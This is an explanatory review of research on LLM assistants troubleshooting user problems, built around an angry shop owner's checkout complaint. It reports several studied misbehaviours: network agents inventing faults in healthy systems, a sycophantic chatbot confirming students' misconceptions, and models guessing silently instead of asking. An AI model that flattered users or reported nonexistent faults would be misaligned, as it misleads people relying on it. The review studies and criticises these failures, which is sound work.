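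The team tested three proprietary models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4) and three open-weight models (DeepSeek 3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.6). They used a language model to judge the answers. GPT-5.4 did best overall, but all six made substantial errors when diagnosing circuit boards and deciding what to do first. Models often recommended risky recovery steps before the user had secured their data. They also gave generic computer advice that left out a critical next step.

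The technicians worked from the text and never saw the devices, so their reference solutions are expert opinions, not confirmed diagnoses. Each model could reply only once and was told to be concise and actionable. The test therefore measures how well a model advises on an incomplete description, but not whether it could have got a better one from the user.

Caminha, Silva and colleagues (July 2025), in *Evaluating LLMs and Prompting Strategies for Automated Hardware Diagnosis from Textual User-Reports*, had 29 models name the faulty part of a computer from a short complaint. The models included Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Mistral Small 24B. The best F1 score was 0.76, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines how often a model is right when it names a part with the share of that part's faults it finds. The 853 complaints came from technical forums, surveys of IT professionals and synthetic text,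 so not all of them are in the words of someone with a broken computer.

Even the best score may overstate how well the models diagnose problems. The instructions required each model to choose exactly one of eight parts, with no way to express doubt or ask a question. The researchers give "My screen is flickering" as an example of a user's message, but the screen is not among the eight parts. If the real cause were a loose screen cable, a model that followed the instructions and chose the video card would give the user a wrong diagnosis with no sign of doubt.

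### Who and what is missing from the records

Researchers' selection methods tend to favour people who explain themselves well and keep replying. Lowe and colleagues discarded unanswered questions. Qu and colleagues labelled only threads with an accepted answer. Sungur and colleagues required the reporter to have commented after a maintainer asked for more information, which helps explain why 80.5% of the questions in their data have answers, a far higher share than in Breu's random sample. Rahman and colleagues ranked Reddit posts by how much response they attracted, then removed those that relied on a picture without enough text. Each of these criteria could easily exclude a message like the shop owner's.

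Some people never report a problem. Before the FeedAIde study, the gym's app had about 20 active users, who had sent two reports in more than a year. The researchers learned of other problems to use in their test partly because employees had mentioned them in person.

These datasets also contain little real anger. Paid actors have no lost sales to be upset about. Rahman and colleagues cut personal narratives from the Reddit posts to isolate the technical problem, which probably removed much of the frustration. In MSDialog, greetings and thanks are among the most common labels. Angry threads may also be less likely to reach a solution, which would make them rarer in datasets of solved threads. A developer in Bettenburg's survey remarked that rude or sarcastic reports don't help people get their problems addressed. A model that learns only from such data will have few examples of how to get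 useful details from an angry user.

Company support logs should contain more of these people, but they have faults too. In *Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation* (March 2026), Ma, Shen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on tickets from a cloud-computing service and found that the tickets record what an engineer replied but not why. In one ticket, a database query worked on test data but failed on the real table. The engineer told the customer to run it again on the real table and send the full log. The engineer did this because the failure depended on the environment and an immediate answer would have been wrong, but the ticket doesn't include that reason. A model that copies the reply may learn to request logs without learning when they are needed.

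A log also records only one reply, even when several would have been valid. For example, when a customer asked how to tell which tables had been synchronised, the engineer asked whether they were using an offline task. Pointing them to the right settings page would have been equally good, but would be marked wrong in a test based on the log.

The team therefore had models propose other replies and used two AI judges to decide which to accept. This roughly doubled the number of accepted replies in the training data, from 5,120 to 10,127. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 0.178 against the logged replies and 0.299 against the larger set. Some increase was inevitable, since accepting more replies can only raise a score. Ordinary training on the engineers' replies made the model slightly better at matching the log, raising the first score to 0.193, but no better at giving valid replies, with the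 second score almost unchanged at 0.293.

To fill in the missing reasons, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write an explanation for each logged reply and a plan for the next few turns. Training on both raised the score on the larger set to 0.337, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.441. The explanations are plausible reconstructions, but the engineers may have had other reasons. In live use, engineers adopted 46.63% of the final model's replies, which is a good sign but doesn't measure how many customers' problems were solved. Outside researchers can't check the tickets to find out, because the dataset is proprietary.

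## What does frustration tell an assistant, and how should it respond?

Public support datasets contain little real anger, so researchers who study frustration have used calls to live phone systems and people's own reports of which answers disappointed them. The shop owner's capitals and "STILL" make their frustration easier to recognize than that of most people in these studies.

### Keyword rules and language models

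Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues collected 555 conversations from a week of calls to an automated system that books appointments and transfers callers (*Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, November 2024). Three annotators marked whether each caller was frustrated. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The company's own detector looked for swear words, insults and openly negative words. The researchers compared it with several alternatives:

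| Detector | Share of frustrated conversations it found | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 1% | 100% |
| Sentiment classifier (RoBERTa), last message only | 58% | 51% |
| Classifier using repetition, length and similar features | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 96% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, two examples | 96% | 75% |

The keyword rules never raised a false alarm, but they missed almost all the frustrated callers. Callers used about three words per turn and tended to show frustration by repeating themselves. In one typical case, a caller can only come after 6 pm because of work, and the system offers the next free slot anyway. The caller has good reason to be annoyed but may just repeat the request.

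The language models did well largely because they could read the whole conversation. GPT-4o's F1 score, averaged over frustrated and calm conversations, fell from 0.86 to 0.67 when it saw only the caller's last message. The sentiment classifier, by contrast, did much worse with the whole conversation, partly because the system's own apologies made the exchange look negative.

Repetition can also be a misleading sign of frustration. People who turn down several appointment times in a row may just be busy, and all the methods produced false alarms in long negotiations of this kind. The language models did poorly on conversations of up to three turns, which is a problem for an assistant that has to respond to a user's first message.

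### What users report about themselves

An annotator can miss dissatisfaction that a user feels but does not express. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (November 2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, avoided this problem by using conversations in which users had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. The team then tested whether the user's next message showed the dissatisfaction. The English data had 824 messages from 107 conversations, and 17.8% of the messages followed a dissatisfying answer.

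The score is roughly the share of a detector's flags that are correct, averaged over every level of strictness. Random guessing would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% when it read only the message, and the best methods reached about 33%. Text therefore contains some evidence of dissatisfaction, but not enough to rely on.

Some of the messages from dissatisfied users look calm. One user collecting unusual uses for a brick asked for "10 more", was dissatisfied with the list that came back, and then asked for "5 more". An assistant would probably take the second request as a sign that the user liked that list.

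Including the user's previous message helped methods that look for unusual messages, raising one method's score from 20.0% to 32.8%, but gave no real benefit to GPT-5.1 or the other models that sorted messages into two classes. The messages that became easier to detect were short, averaging about 10 words, and noticeably different in style from the previous one. A change in how someone writes may therefore be a better clue than the style itself. For example, if the shop owner always types in capitals, the capitals are weak evidence of frustration.

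This benefit did not appear in Polish, Spanish or Japanese. Those samples had only 6 to 26 conversations each, so the difference could be due to chance. The English result is also less reliable than it looks, because messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and the test data.

Giving GPT-5.1 the assistant's previous answer lowered its score to 19.9%. The researchers' example suggests the model mistook an ordinary change of topic for dissatisfaction.

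### When the words give nothing away

Spoken answers can be so short that a transcript gives almost no sign of whether the speaker is frustrated. Michael, Ellis and colleagues (November 2026), in *Does the Voice Matter?*, studied follow-up calls that an automated agent made to eye patients. About 59% of the patients' turns were one or two words long. In two of the calls, patients answered similar questions with "Some of the time", and annotators who listened to the recordings heard frustration in only one of the answers.

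The team tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B and Voxtral Mini 3B on 714 turns from 30 calls. Annotators had marked 39 one-word turns as frustrated, and each model detected only three or four of them from the transcript.

In a test on six of the calls, adding up to six of the patient's previous turns raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues found a large benefit from earlier turns, but they were judging whole conversations. A caller who has asked three times for a human is easy to recognise as frustrated, while a patient answering a list of medical questions has less reason to repeat anything.

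Whether sound helped depended on the model and its instructions. When told to pay attention to how the patient spoke, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39 turns in which the patient was frustrated, but it also flagged 77 of the 278 one-word turns in which the patient was not. With a more general instruction, it caught only four of the 39. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash caught four even when told to pay attention to how the patient spoke, so a company that upgrades its model would need to test this again.

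Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. They do little harm if the agent only asks its next question more gently, but they waste a lot of nurses' time if a nurse has to come to the phone for every flag.

### What is the user frustrated about?

A detector that reports only whether a user is frustrated does not identify what they are frustrated with. Some callers in the appointment study were annoyed with the service because no suitable times were available, while others were annoyed with the assistant because it kept offering times they had turned down. Some patients in the clinical calls did not want to talk to an automated clinician at all, so a better next question might not have satisfied them.

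The shop owner complains about both the product ("checkout is STILL broken") and the assistant ("you said you fixed this"). The frustration may also have a cause the message doesn't mention, such as a late supplier or a bad night's sleep. The assistant can do something about the two complaints, but it has no good reason to guess at other causes.

Anger is also weak evidence about the technical fault. The owner would presumably be about equally angry if the cause were A, B or C, and evidence that is equally likely under every explanation doesn't change their relative probabilities, which stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Facts in the complaint can change those probabilities, such as what the earlier fix altered and whether the page looks any different now.

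### Does an angry tone make the answer worse?

Emotional wording can make a model less accurate even when the facts stay the same. In *TEMPER* (April 2026), Dokme, Reichman and Heck trained a small model to rewrite 900 arithmetic and science problems in six emotional tones while keeping every number and relationship. They tested eighteen models, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-5.4 and o3. The emotional versions generally lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points, and by about 1 to 3 points for the strongest models.

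In one problem, Elvis drives west for 5 hours and east for 8 hours at 18 mph, and the model has to work out how far he is from home. Qwen 2.5 3B correctly answered 54 miles with the original wording. In a version full of disgust, which called the hours "revolting" and the speed "pathetic", it added the two distances and answered 234.

Anger lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points across the models and the three sets of problems, compared with 6.4 for disgust and 5.2 for fear.

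The researchers also had their model rewrite the emotional versions in neutral language, without seeing the originals. This recovered 70% of the problems that a model had solved in the original wording but failed in the emotional one. Rewording the originals without emotion made no consistent difference, and neither did archaic or bureaucratic language, so unfamiliar wording alone does not seem to be the cause. Telling a model to ignore emotional language was a poor substitute for rewriting, as it helped two of the eight models tested this way and made the loss larger for five.

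Emotion is less clearly the cause of the strongest models' lower scores. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the six frontier models averaged 96.5% on the originals, 94.2% on the emotional versions and 95.0% on the neutral rewrites, so most of the drop remained after the emotion was removed. GPT-5.4 scored 95.8% on both kinds of rewrite. Small changes in meaning could have remained in both versions, despite automatic and human checks.

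### Why other studies find less

Several studies published in 2026 found much smaller effects, partly because of how the researchers added emotion to the prompts. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (April 2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues put a short emotional sentence before an otherwise unchanged question. They tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 on six sets of questions, and accuracy usually changed little. Stronger wording on medical questions made a modest further difference. Results varied most on questions about social situations, where a person's feelings may be relevant to the answer.

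An additional test on GSM8K, which also included GPT-OSS, helps reconcile these findings with *TEMPER*. With an angry sentence at the start, three of the four models lost less than half a point, and GPT-OSS lost 1.8. Rewording the question itself to sound angry lowered all four models' scores by 1.6 to 2.5 points. Across all six emotions, rewording lowered scores by 1.3 to 7.8 points.

Zhao and colleagues attribute these larger losses to the rewording, but they had no neutral rewording for comparison, so they can't separate the effect of rewording from the effect of emotion. Dokme and colleagues made that comparison, and their results suggest that emotion is a cause, at least in weaker models. Emotional language seems to do the most harm when it is mixed in with the facts. A model can easily ignore an angry opening sentence, but in a fully rewritten problem the emotional words sit next to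 the numbers it needs. In an analysis of four small models, emotional language seemed to draw attention away from a key fact in 30.0% of the failures on emotional problems. The corresponding figure for failures on the original problems was 4.5%.

The choice of model matters too. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, May 2026) tested four models on 570 multiple-choice questions, preceded by openings ranging from flattery to threats. A second study, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, July 2026), had the same models explain their reasoning step by step. The table gives accuracy with a neutral opening and with a very rude one, such as calling the model stupid.

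| Model | May: neutral | May: very rude | July: neutral | July: very rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.2% | 87.8% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.4% | 78.0% | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.1% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 67.0% | 88.3% | 86.0% |

Rudeness lowered GPT-5 nano's score by more than four points in the first study but did not lower it in the second. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern. The exact openings differed between the studies, so the reasoning may not be the only cause, but the reversals make it hard to believe any general rule that rudeness helps or hurts.

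In the July study, tone had a larger effect on answer length, which varied by up to 44% for one model. Some of that variation was probably not due to tone. GPT-4o gave its shortest answers after the rude opening, which also included an instruction not to write any extra text.

*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (Patel, Liang and colleagues, April 2026) found that anger barely changed GPT-4o mini's accuracy, which fell from 93.0% to 92.9%. The study is weak evidence for either side, because it did not test whether its differences were statistically significant and the same model helped write the prompts and judge the answers.

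The shop owner's message is probably closer to a fully rewritten problem than to a calm question with an angry opening, because the same few words express both the complaint and the facts. As a simple precaution, the assistant can restate the request neutrally before working on it. The restatement would say that clicking the checkout button has no visible effect and that an earlier fix has not changed that for the owner. It has to leave out the anger but keep the failed fix, and even the rewriting model in *TEMPER* changed the meaning in about 2% of its neutral versions.

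All these experiments used questions with a known answer and enough information to reach it, so they don't show whether a user's anger makes an assistant more likely to guess when it should ask.

### Frustrated words and frustrated voices

If a model's answers stay the same when a user sounds frustrated, it may be handling the frustration well, or it may not have detected it. Luo, Lu and Salam (November 2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, designed a study to distinguish these cases. They define robustness to user frustration as detecting the frustration without giving worse help because of it.

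The team recorded each of 353 tasks in four versions, using synthetic speech. The wording was either neutral or frustrated, and so was the voice, which gave 1,412 clips in total. The tasks tested knowledge, science, maths and following instructions. Eight models that process sound directly did each task and, in a separate request, judged whether the voice was neutral or frustrated, ignoring the words. Combining the two measurements gives four possible results:

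| | Accuracy stays about the same | Accuracy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports the frustration | Genuine robustness | Drift caused by emotion |
| Model does not report it | Unchanged, but no evidence of robustness | Sensitivity to something it does not report |

The models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, Muse Spark 1.3, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and MiMo-Audio-7B. When only the wording was frustrated, they labelled 40% to 75% of the clips as frustrated, despite instructions to ignore the words. Their accuracy changed by −3.9 to +2.6 points, which the researchers count as genuine robustness.

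When only the voice was frustrated, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the clips as frustrated. People who listened to short excerpts classified the voice correctly 65.3% of the time, so the frustration was mild but audible. Seven of the models detected strong, acted anger in at least 73% of clips, so they can recognise obvious emotion in a voice. Accuracy with the frustrated voice was stable for seven of the eight models, but because they did not report the frustration, this does not show how accurate they would be if they did. MiMo-V2.6-Flash scored 7.7 points higher with the frustrated voice, for no clear reason.

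The finding on wording does not rule out the small losses that *TEMPER* found in strong models. Luo and colleagues counted accuracy as changed only if the difference was statistically clear and larger than five points, so they would still have classed a model with a real loss of two points as robust.

Their definition also covers only part of what the shop owner needs. An assistant could answer separate exam questions as accurately as usual and still offer the shop owner the same fix again, because those questions don't test whether it remembers an earlier promise. In a support conversation, some of what a user says in frustration should change the answer.

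### What acknowledgement can do

Computers can reduce some of the frustration they cause. In *This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (2002), Klein, Moon and Picard proposed that systems should actively help people recover from negative emotions, and they built a text-based agent to do this. According to Picard's (2005) summary, the agent first recognised that a situation was frustrating and checked whether the user was willing to talk. It then listened actively, expressed sympathy or apologised on the computer's behalf, and left room to correct misunderstandings.

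The researchers compared this agent with two alternatives in an experiment with 70 people, one that ignored people's feelings and one that let them vent. People who had the supportive agent, which showed some understanding of their complaints, showed less frustration in their behaviour than either of the other groups (p < 0.01), and the result held across age and gender.

The experiment measured frustration, not whether anyone's problem got fixed. In *Computer Response to User Frustration*, the thesis behind this work, Klein claims only that people may benefit emotionally in the short term. The result is also more than twenty years old. An apology from a computer may have been a pleasant surprise then, but many people have since read dozens from chatbots that then repeated the same mistake, so it would be risky to assume the effect is as large today.

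An acknowledgement also has to be true. If the assistant tells the shop owner, "I'm sorry, my last fix was wrong," that may be false if A is the cause. The assistant would then have misdiagnosed the problem and might undo a working repair. It is safer to say that the checkout still isn't working for the owner after the fix, which is true whichever cause is correct. The assistant can also say this when the earlier promise came in a conversation it can no longer see.

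### When warmth makes a model less accurate

Training a model to sound warm in every reply may make its answers less reliable. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (July 2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote the model's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

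Training models to be warmer raised their chance of giving a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the test. When the question included a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the original models'. An assistant trained this way could be a poor choice for users who are wrong about what has broken.

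The gap also varied with the user's emotion. It was 6.8 points on plain questions and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but anger made no significant difference. For an angry shop owner using a warm model, the gap would probably be about its usual size.

Several checks suggest that the warm style itself caused the extra errors. The team trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original model's to 13 points lower. Warm models also gave somewhat shorter answers, but this explained little of the difference. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

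Developers could easily miss the problem, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths, apart from a drop for the smallest model on one test.

The models in this study are now old, and a company might find a way to train for warmth without losing accuracy. The tests also used single questions rather than troubleshooting conversations. The results are a reason to be wary of giving an assistant a warm personality, but they do not show that one sympathetic clause does any harm.

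### Two replies to the shop owner

An assistant that responds mainly to the shop owner's mood might write:

> I'm so sorry you're still dealing with this! I completely understand how frustrating it must be when your business depends on it. You've been so patient, and I promise we'll get your checkout working again.

The reply is so generic that it could also answer a complaint about a late parcel. The owner learns nothing about the fault, has nothing to try, and must write again to get any help. It also makes another promise to someone who is complaining that the last one failed.

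A better reply acknowledges the failed fix and moves straight on to the fault:

> The last fix didn't get checkout working, so let's check something else. Could you open your shop in a private window (your browser's menu may call it "incognito"), click the payment button there, and tell me what happens? If it works, your normal window is probably showing an old copy of the page. If nothing happens, I'll look at the button and the payment company next.

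In the first clause, the assistant responds to both "STILL" and "you said you fixed this" without deciding whose fault it was. The owner then has one thing to do, which needs no technical vocabulary. A private window normally doesn't use the old stored copy, so the result should help separate A from B and C. The assistant also states its guess openly and tells the owner what will happen if the guess is wrong.

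This reply doesn't depend on reading the owner's mood correctly. If the owner is calmer than the capitals suggest, or is angry about something else, the acknowledgement only adds a few words to read, and the test is still worth doing.

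## Why do assistants settle on the wrong problem with confidence?

An assistant can confidently misdiagnose a problem in at least four ways. It may notice that the message fits several causes and pick one anyway. It may fill in missing facts without saying that they are missing. It may accept the user's mistaken explanation of the cause. Or it may guess early and keep to the guess even when later messages point to a different cause. A fix for one of these may not help with another.

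### Noticing the ambiguity and answering anyway

A model that recognizes a question as ambiguous may still answer it as if it were clear. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested this with 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions of *Annie*.

They ran three tests. In one, models answered the questions. In another, models judged whether each question was ambiguous. For the third, GPT-5 nano read the answers from the first test and recorded whether each contained a clarifying question. The ten models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Qwen2.5, all of which are now old. These are the results for six of them:

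| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

The models recognised ambiguity far more often than they asked about it, but they were worse at recognising it than the paper's title suggests. GPT-4o recognised most of the ambiguous questions partly because it judged most questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B could barely tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. If these models had asked for clarification whenever they judged a question ambiguous, in many cases they would have asked needlessly about half or more of the clear ones.

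With relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more accurately but asked for clarification even less often. On ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. GPT-4o's rate of recognising ambiguous questions also fell, from 80.3% to 62.4%. A passage about one *Annie* film makes the question easy to answer without showing which film the user meant. Similarly, an assistant that finds a help page about broken button scripts may take it as support for B, although the page contains nothing about this shop.

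The test probably understates how well the models coped. They were prompted to answer, and the labels had no separate category for a reply that covers several interpretations, so a list of all the actresses would have counted as a plain answer. Su and Cardie suspect training is to blame, because it rewards answers that people rate as helpful.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026) puts replies that state an assumption in their own category. The researchers removed details from three sets of research questions and gave them to DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. When they removed every kind of detail, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the set, and the other two agents in 2% at most. The agents stated an assumption and went ahead in 6% to 51% of runs, and showed no sign of knowing that anything was missing in 48% to 93%.

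Average scores for meeting the original request fell by 26% to 65%, but the two agents that cite sources cited them about as accurately as before. One question was about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the question left out the surgery, DR Tulu wrote largely about patients who cough up blood, and its score halved. Someone could check every citation in such a report, find them all accurate, and still not have an answer to their question.

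### Filling the gaps without saying so

Coding agents can do more damage with a wrong assumption because they change code. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much missing details hurt these agents' performance. The study first appeared in February 2025, and the team later added newer models.

The study used 500 real bug reports and feature requests for Python projects, all of which human annotators had judged complete enough to solve. GPT-4o cut each one down to a vague summary. Agents then worked from the full report, the summary alone, or the summary with the chance to question a simulated reporter, played by GPT-4o with access to the full text. The study used the projects' own tests to check whether each solution worked.

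Asking questions helped all six models, by up to 74% over working from the summary alone. With a gain of that size, an agent that solved 20 problems in 100 without asking would solve about 35. Even after asking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku reached only about 80% of their success rate with the full report, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 61%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. If no model did better than 80%, the one that gained 74% reached at most 46% of its full-report success rate without asking (80 divided by 1.74), so it lost more than half of its successes when details were missing.

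Better programming skill made little difference here. Claude Sonnet 4 is a much stronger programmer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but after asking questions it solved 41.8% of the problems, while the older model solved 39.6%.

The agents asked in that experiment because the prompt required it. In a second test, each agent received either the full report or the summary, with permission to ask if anything was unclear. When given the summary, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask 44% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81%, and Qwen 3 Coder every time. When the agents were told that their success depended on asking, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask with only 18% of the summaries and asked needlessly with only 3% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder still never asked, while Llama 3.1 asked nearly every time, including with 93% of the full reports. A developer can't assume that adding "ask if unsure" to a prompt will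 work without testing it on the model they're using.

A silent guess can be right. One summary concerned how a program interprets two-digit years in web dates. Qwen 3 Coder recalled the relevant internet standards, decided that the program's cutoff year was wrong, and changed it without asking. The change was correct, but an agent that misremembered the standards would have behaved in much the same way, so a user watching it work could not have told whether it was right. The researchers also suspect that some models had seen these problems in training.

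An agent must also use the answer it gets. Qwen 3 Coder often searched the code for the files it needed to change even after the reporter had told it which ones they were. The Claude Sonnet models tended to read the code first and ask only about what they could not find there. An assistant with access to the shop's website could likewise inspect the button's script before asking the owner anything.

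These effects may not be the same size for real users. The summaries were vaguer than most incomplete reports, which often contain an error message or some code. The simulated reporter also answered promptly and knew which files needed changing, which a real one rarely does.

### Believing the user's account

Users often report a cause along with the symptom, and that cause may be wrong. In August 2026, Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues tested in *FaulT-Bench* whether wrong causes mislead agents that troubleshoot computer networks. They wrote 200 support tickets for eight emulated networks. The networks ran real networking software, so an agent could check any claim for itself.

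Three agents each tried every ticket three times. Claude Code and SADE used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and SADE also had written procedures for diagnosing common faults. ReAct used GPT-5. GPT-5 mini scored each diagnosis from 0 to 1, mainly for correctness.

| What the ticket says | Tickets | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a real fault accurately | 80 | 0.932 |
| Blames the wrong device for a real fault | 24 | 0.957 |
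| Gives the wrong cause for a real fault | 24 | 0.911 |
| Reports a fault in a healthy network | 72 | 0.820 |

Users who blamed the wrong device or cause did almost no harm. A real fault leaves evidence, such as a stopped program or a missing route, and the agents dropped the user's theory once they found that evidence.

The agents failed more often on the healthy networks. In 17% of runs that reached an answer, they reported a fault that didn't exist. They usually disproved the complaint itself, but then kept searching until they found a harmless condition to blame. SADE did this most often, in 24% of its answered runs, compared with 11% for Claude Code, which used the same model without the extra procedures. SADE had information about more kinds of fault, which seems to have given it more conditions to blame.

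If A is true, the shop owner's message could easily lead an agent into the same mistake. An agent that assumes the code is at fault can always find an untidy line to rewrite, and rewriting it might break a working checkout.

Tseng and colleagues also rewrote the 72 false reports in different styles, without changing the networks:

| Style of the report | Average score | Answered runs that reported a fault | Runs that gave no answer |
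|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 0.820 | 17% | 5% |
| Non-technical, certain of a cause | 0.820 | 16% | 9% |
| Non-technical, unsure, gives no cause | 0.675 | 31% | 11% |
| The same, in a demanding tone | 0.714 | 28% | 13% |
| Non-technical, only suspects a cause | 0.638 | 35% | 19% |
| The same, without addresses or device names | 0.497 | 47% | 22% |

Users who were confidently wrong did less harm than vague ones. The researchers attribute this to the agent being able to test and reject a definite claim, while in a vague report it has nothing specific to check. A demanding tone, if anything, made the agents slightly more accurate, so the shop owner's capitals are probably less of a problem than the vague phrase "the thing" in the same request.

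The explanation doesn't fit all three agents equally well. When the non-technical reporter became less certain of the cause, Claude Code's score fell from 0.911 to 0.486, while SADE's fell by only 0.075 and ReAct's by 0.119. Claude Code therefore accounts for much of the average drop. The tests of these styles also used only healthy networks, so the results don't show whether vague reports make real faults harder to find.

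The network agents could look for themselves, and nobody had told them to agree with the user. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (October 2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues studied what happens to beginners when an assistant does agree with them. In their experiment, 24 students each repaired two faulty machine-learning programs, one with an agreeable chatbot and one with a chatbot that corrected mistakes. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1.

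With the corrective chatbot, students closed on average 49.3% of the gap between the program's original score and the best known one. With the agreeable chatbot they closed 4.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. They asked both chatbots a similar number of questions based on misconceptions, but the agreeable one confirmed the mistake more often, and students then spent their time on useless fixes. One student, who received irrelevant code in reply to a mistaken idea and spent several turns trying to make it run, said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

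The students rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful and reliable, and 71% did not notice that one was more agreeable. A company that relies on satisfaction ratings could therefore miss the problem.

The experiment shows how much harm agreement can do, but not how often ordinary assistants cause it. The researchers instructed one chatbot to be agreeable, and a separate model with access to the solutions told both chatbots which of the student's beliefs were wrong. An ordinary assistant doesn't have that help. The researchers also encouraged students to state their theories, because in trials the chatbots behaved alike when students only asked what was wrong. "Just FIX IT" contains no theory for an assistant to agree with, so the risk would have been higher if the owner had added that the button was broken.

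### Holding on to an early guess

Even when the user eventually supplies every missing detail, a model may not use it well. Laban and Hayashi demonstrated this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (May 2025) by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one, the model has to work out how long a boy will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the simulated user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready, then reveals at most one more fact per turn.

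The team tested 15 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The conversations covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and maths. Scores fell by 39% on average when the information arrived in pieces. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on programming and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. The two models trained to reason at length, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

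The splitting did not remove anything important. When all the pieces were in a single message as a bulleted list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two turns were enough to cause trouble.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Over ten attempts at the same task, a model's best results were only 16% lower than with complete instructions, but the gap between its best and worst results more than doubled. The researchers attribute this partly to models offering a full solution too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then building on that solution even when new facts contradict it. Long replies make this worse, because they contain more assumptions that the model can later confuse with what the user said.

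The simulated users never gave up and always revealed everything in the end, which makes the test easier than real conversations. But they also gave only one fact per message, which few real people do, and that makes the test harder.

Later work supports the basic finding but disagrees about its cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (February 2026) argued that models have the necessary ability but misjudge what the user intends, and they reduced the loss in performance with a method aimed at that mismatch. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (May 2026) reported that even frontier models still did worse when information was spread over several messages. They trained small models from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and OLMo families to respond to information given in pieces as they would to the same information given at once,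 and these models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. Getting lost therefore seems to be a habit that training can largely remove, at least in small models.

### How to take back a wrong diagnosis

Restating the facts helps a model recover, but earlier mistakes in the conversation still hurt its performance. Laban and Hayashi tried adding a final message that repeated everything the user had said. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% with the information in pieces to 76.6%. GPT-4o scored 90.9% when given the same facts in a fresh conversation. The main difference between those last two conditions is the earlier exchange, including the model's own failed attempts. Repeating all the known facts at every turn raised the score only to 65.3%.

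The researchers therefore advise users to ask the model to summarize what they have told it, then start a new conversation with that summary. The shop owner is unlikely to know to do this and has no patience for it, but the software could do it in the background by writing a short case summary after each failed attempt and working from that.

The summary has to separate what the user observed from what the assistant assumed. It should include "the button does nothing in a private window" as a fact but "the script is broken" only as a guess, or the error will carry over into the new conversation. It should also list the fixes that failed, since otherwise the assistant may suggest them again.

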